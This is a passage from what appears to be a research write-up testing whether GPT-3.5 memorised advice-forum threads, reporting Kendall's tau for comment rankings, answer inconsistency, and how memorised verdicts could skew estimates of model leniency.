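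They measured agreement with Kendall's tau. When there are no ties, this is the share of comment pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Random ranking would give zero.

| Comments to rank | Posts before the cutoff | Posts after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.069 | 0.071 |
| 4 | −0.008 | 0.000 |
| 2 (the highest- and lowest-scoring) | −0.189 | −0.166 |

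The model did no better on posts that might have been in its training data. Given two comments, it chose the forum's favourite only about 41% of the time.

This is weak evidence against memorisation, because 43% of the pairs of answers contradicted each other when the researchers repeated the same two-comment question. Rankings this inconsistent would probably hide any benefit from having seen a thread. The model might also have been trained on the comments without their scores, which would have left it no ranking to memorise. Current models are far more capable than GPT-3.5, and may both memorise more and answer more consistently.

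Memorisation could make assistants look less lenient, and so more like the forum, than they would on a new quarrel. A model that repeated a memorised verdict would blame the posters in the at-fault set. If models had memorised the verdicts on a tenth of those posts and always repeated them, a 51% average would mean that they cleared about 57% of the rest.
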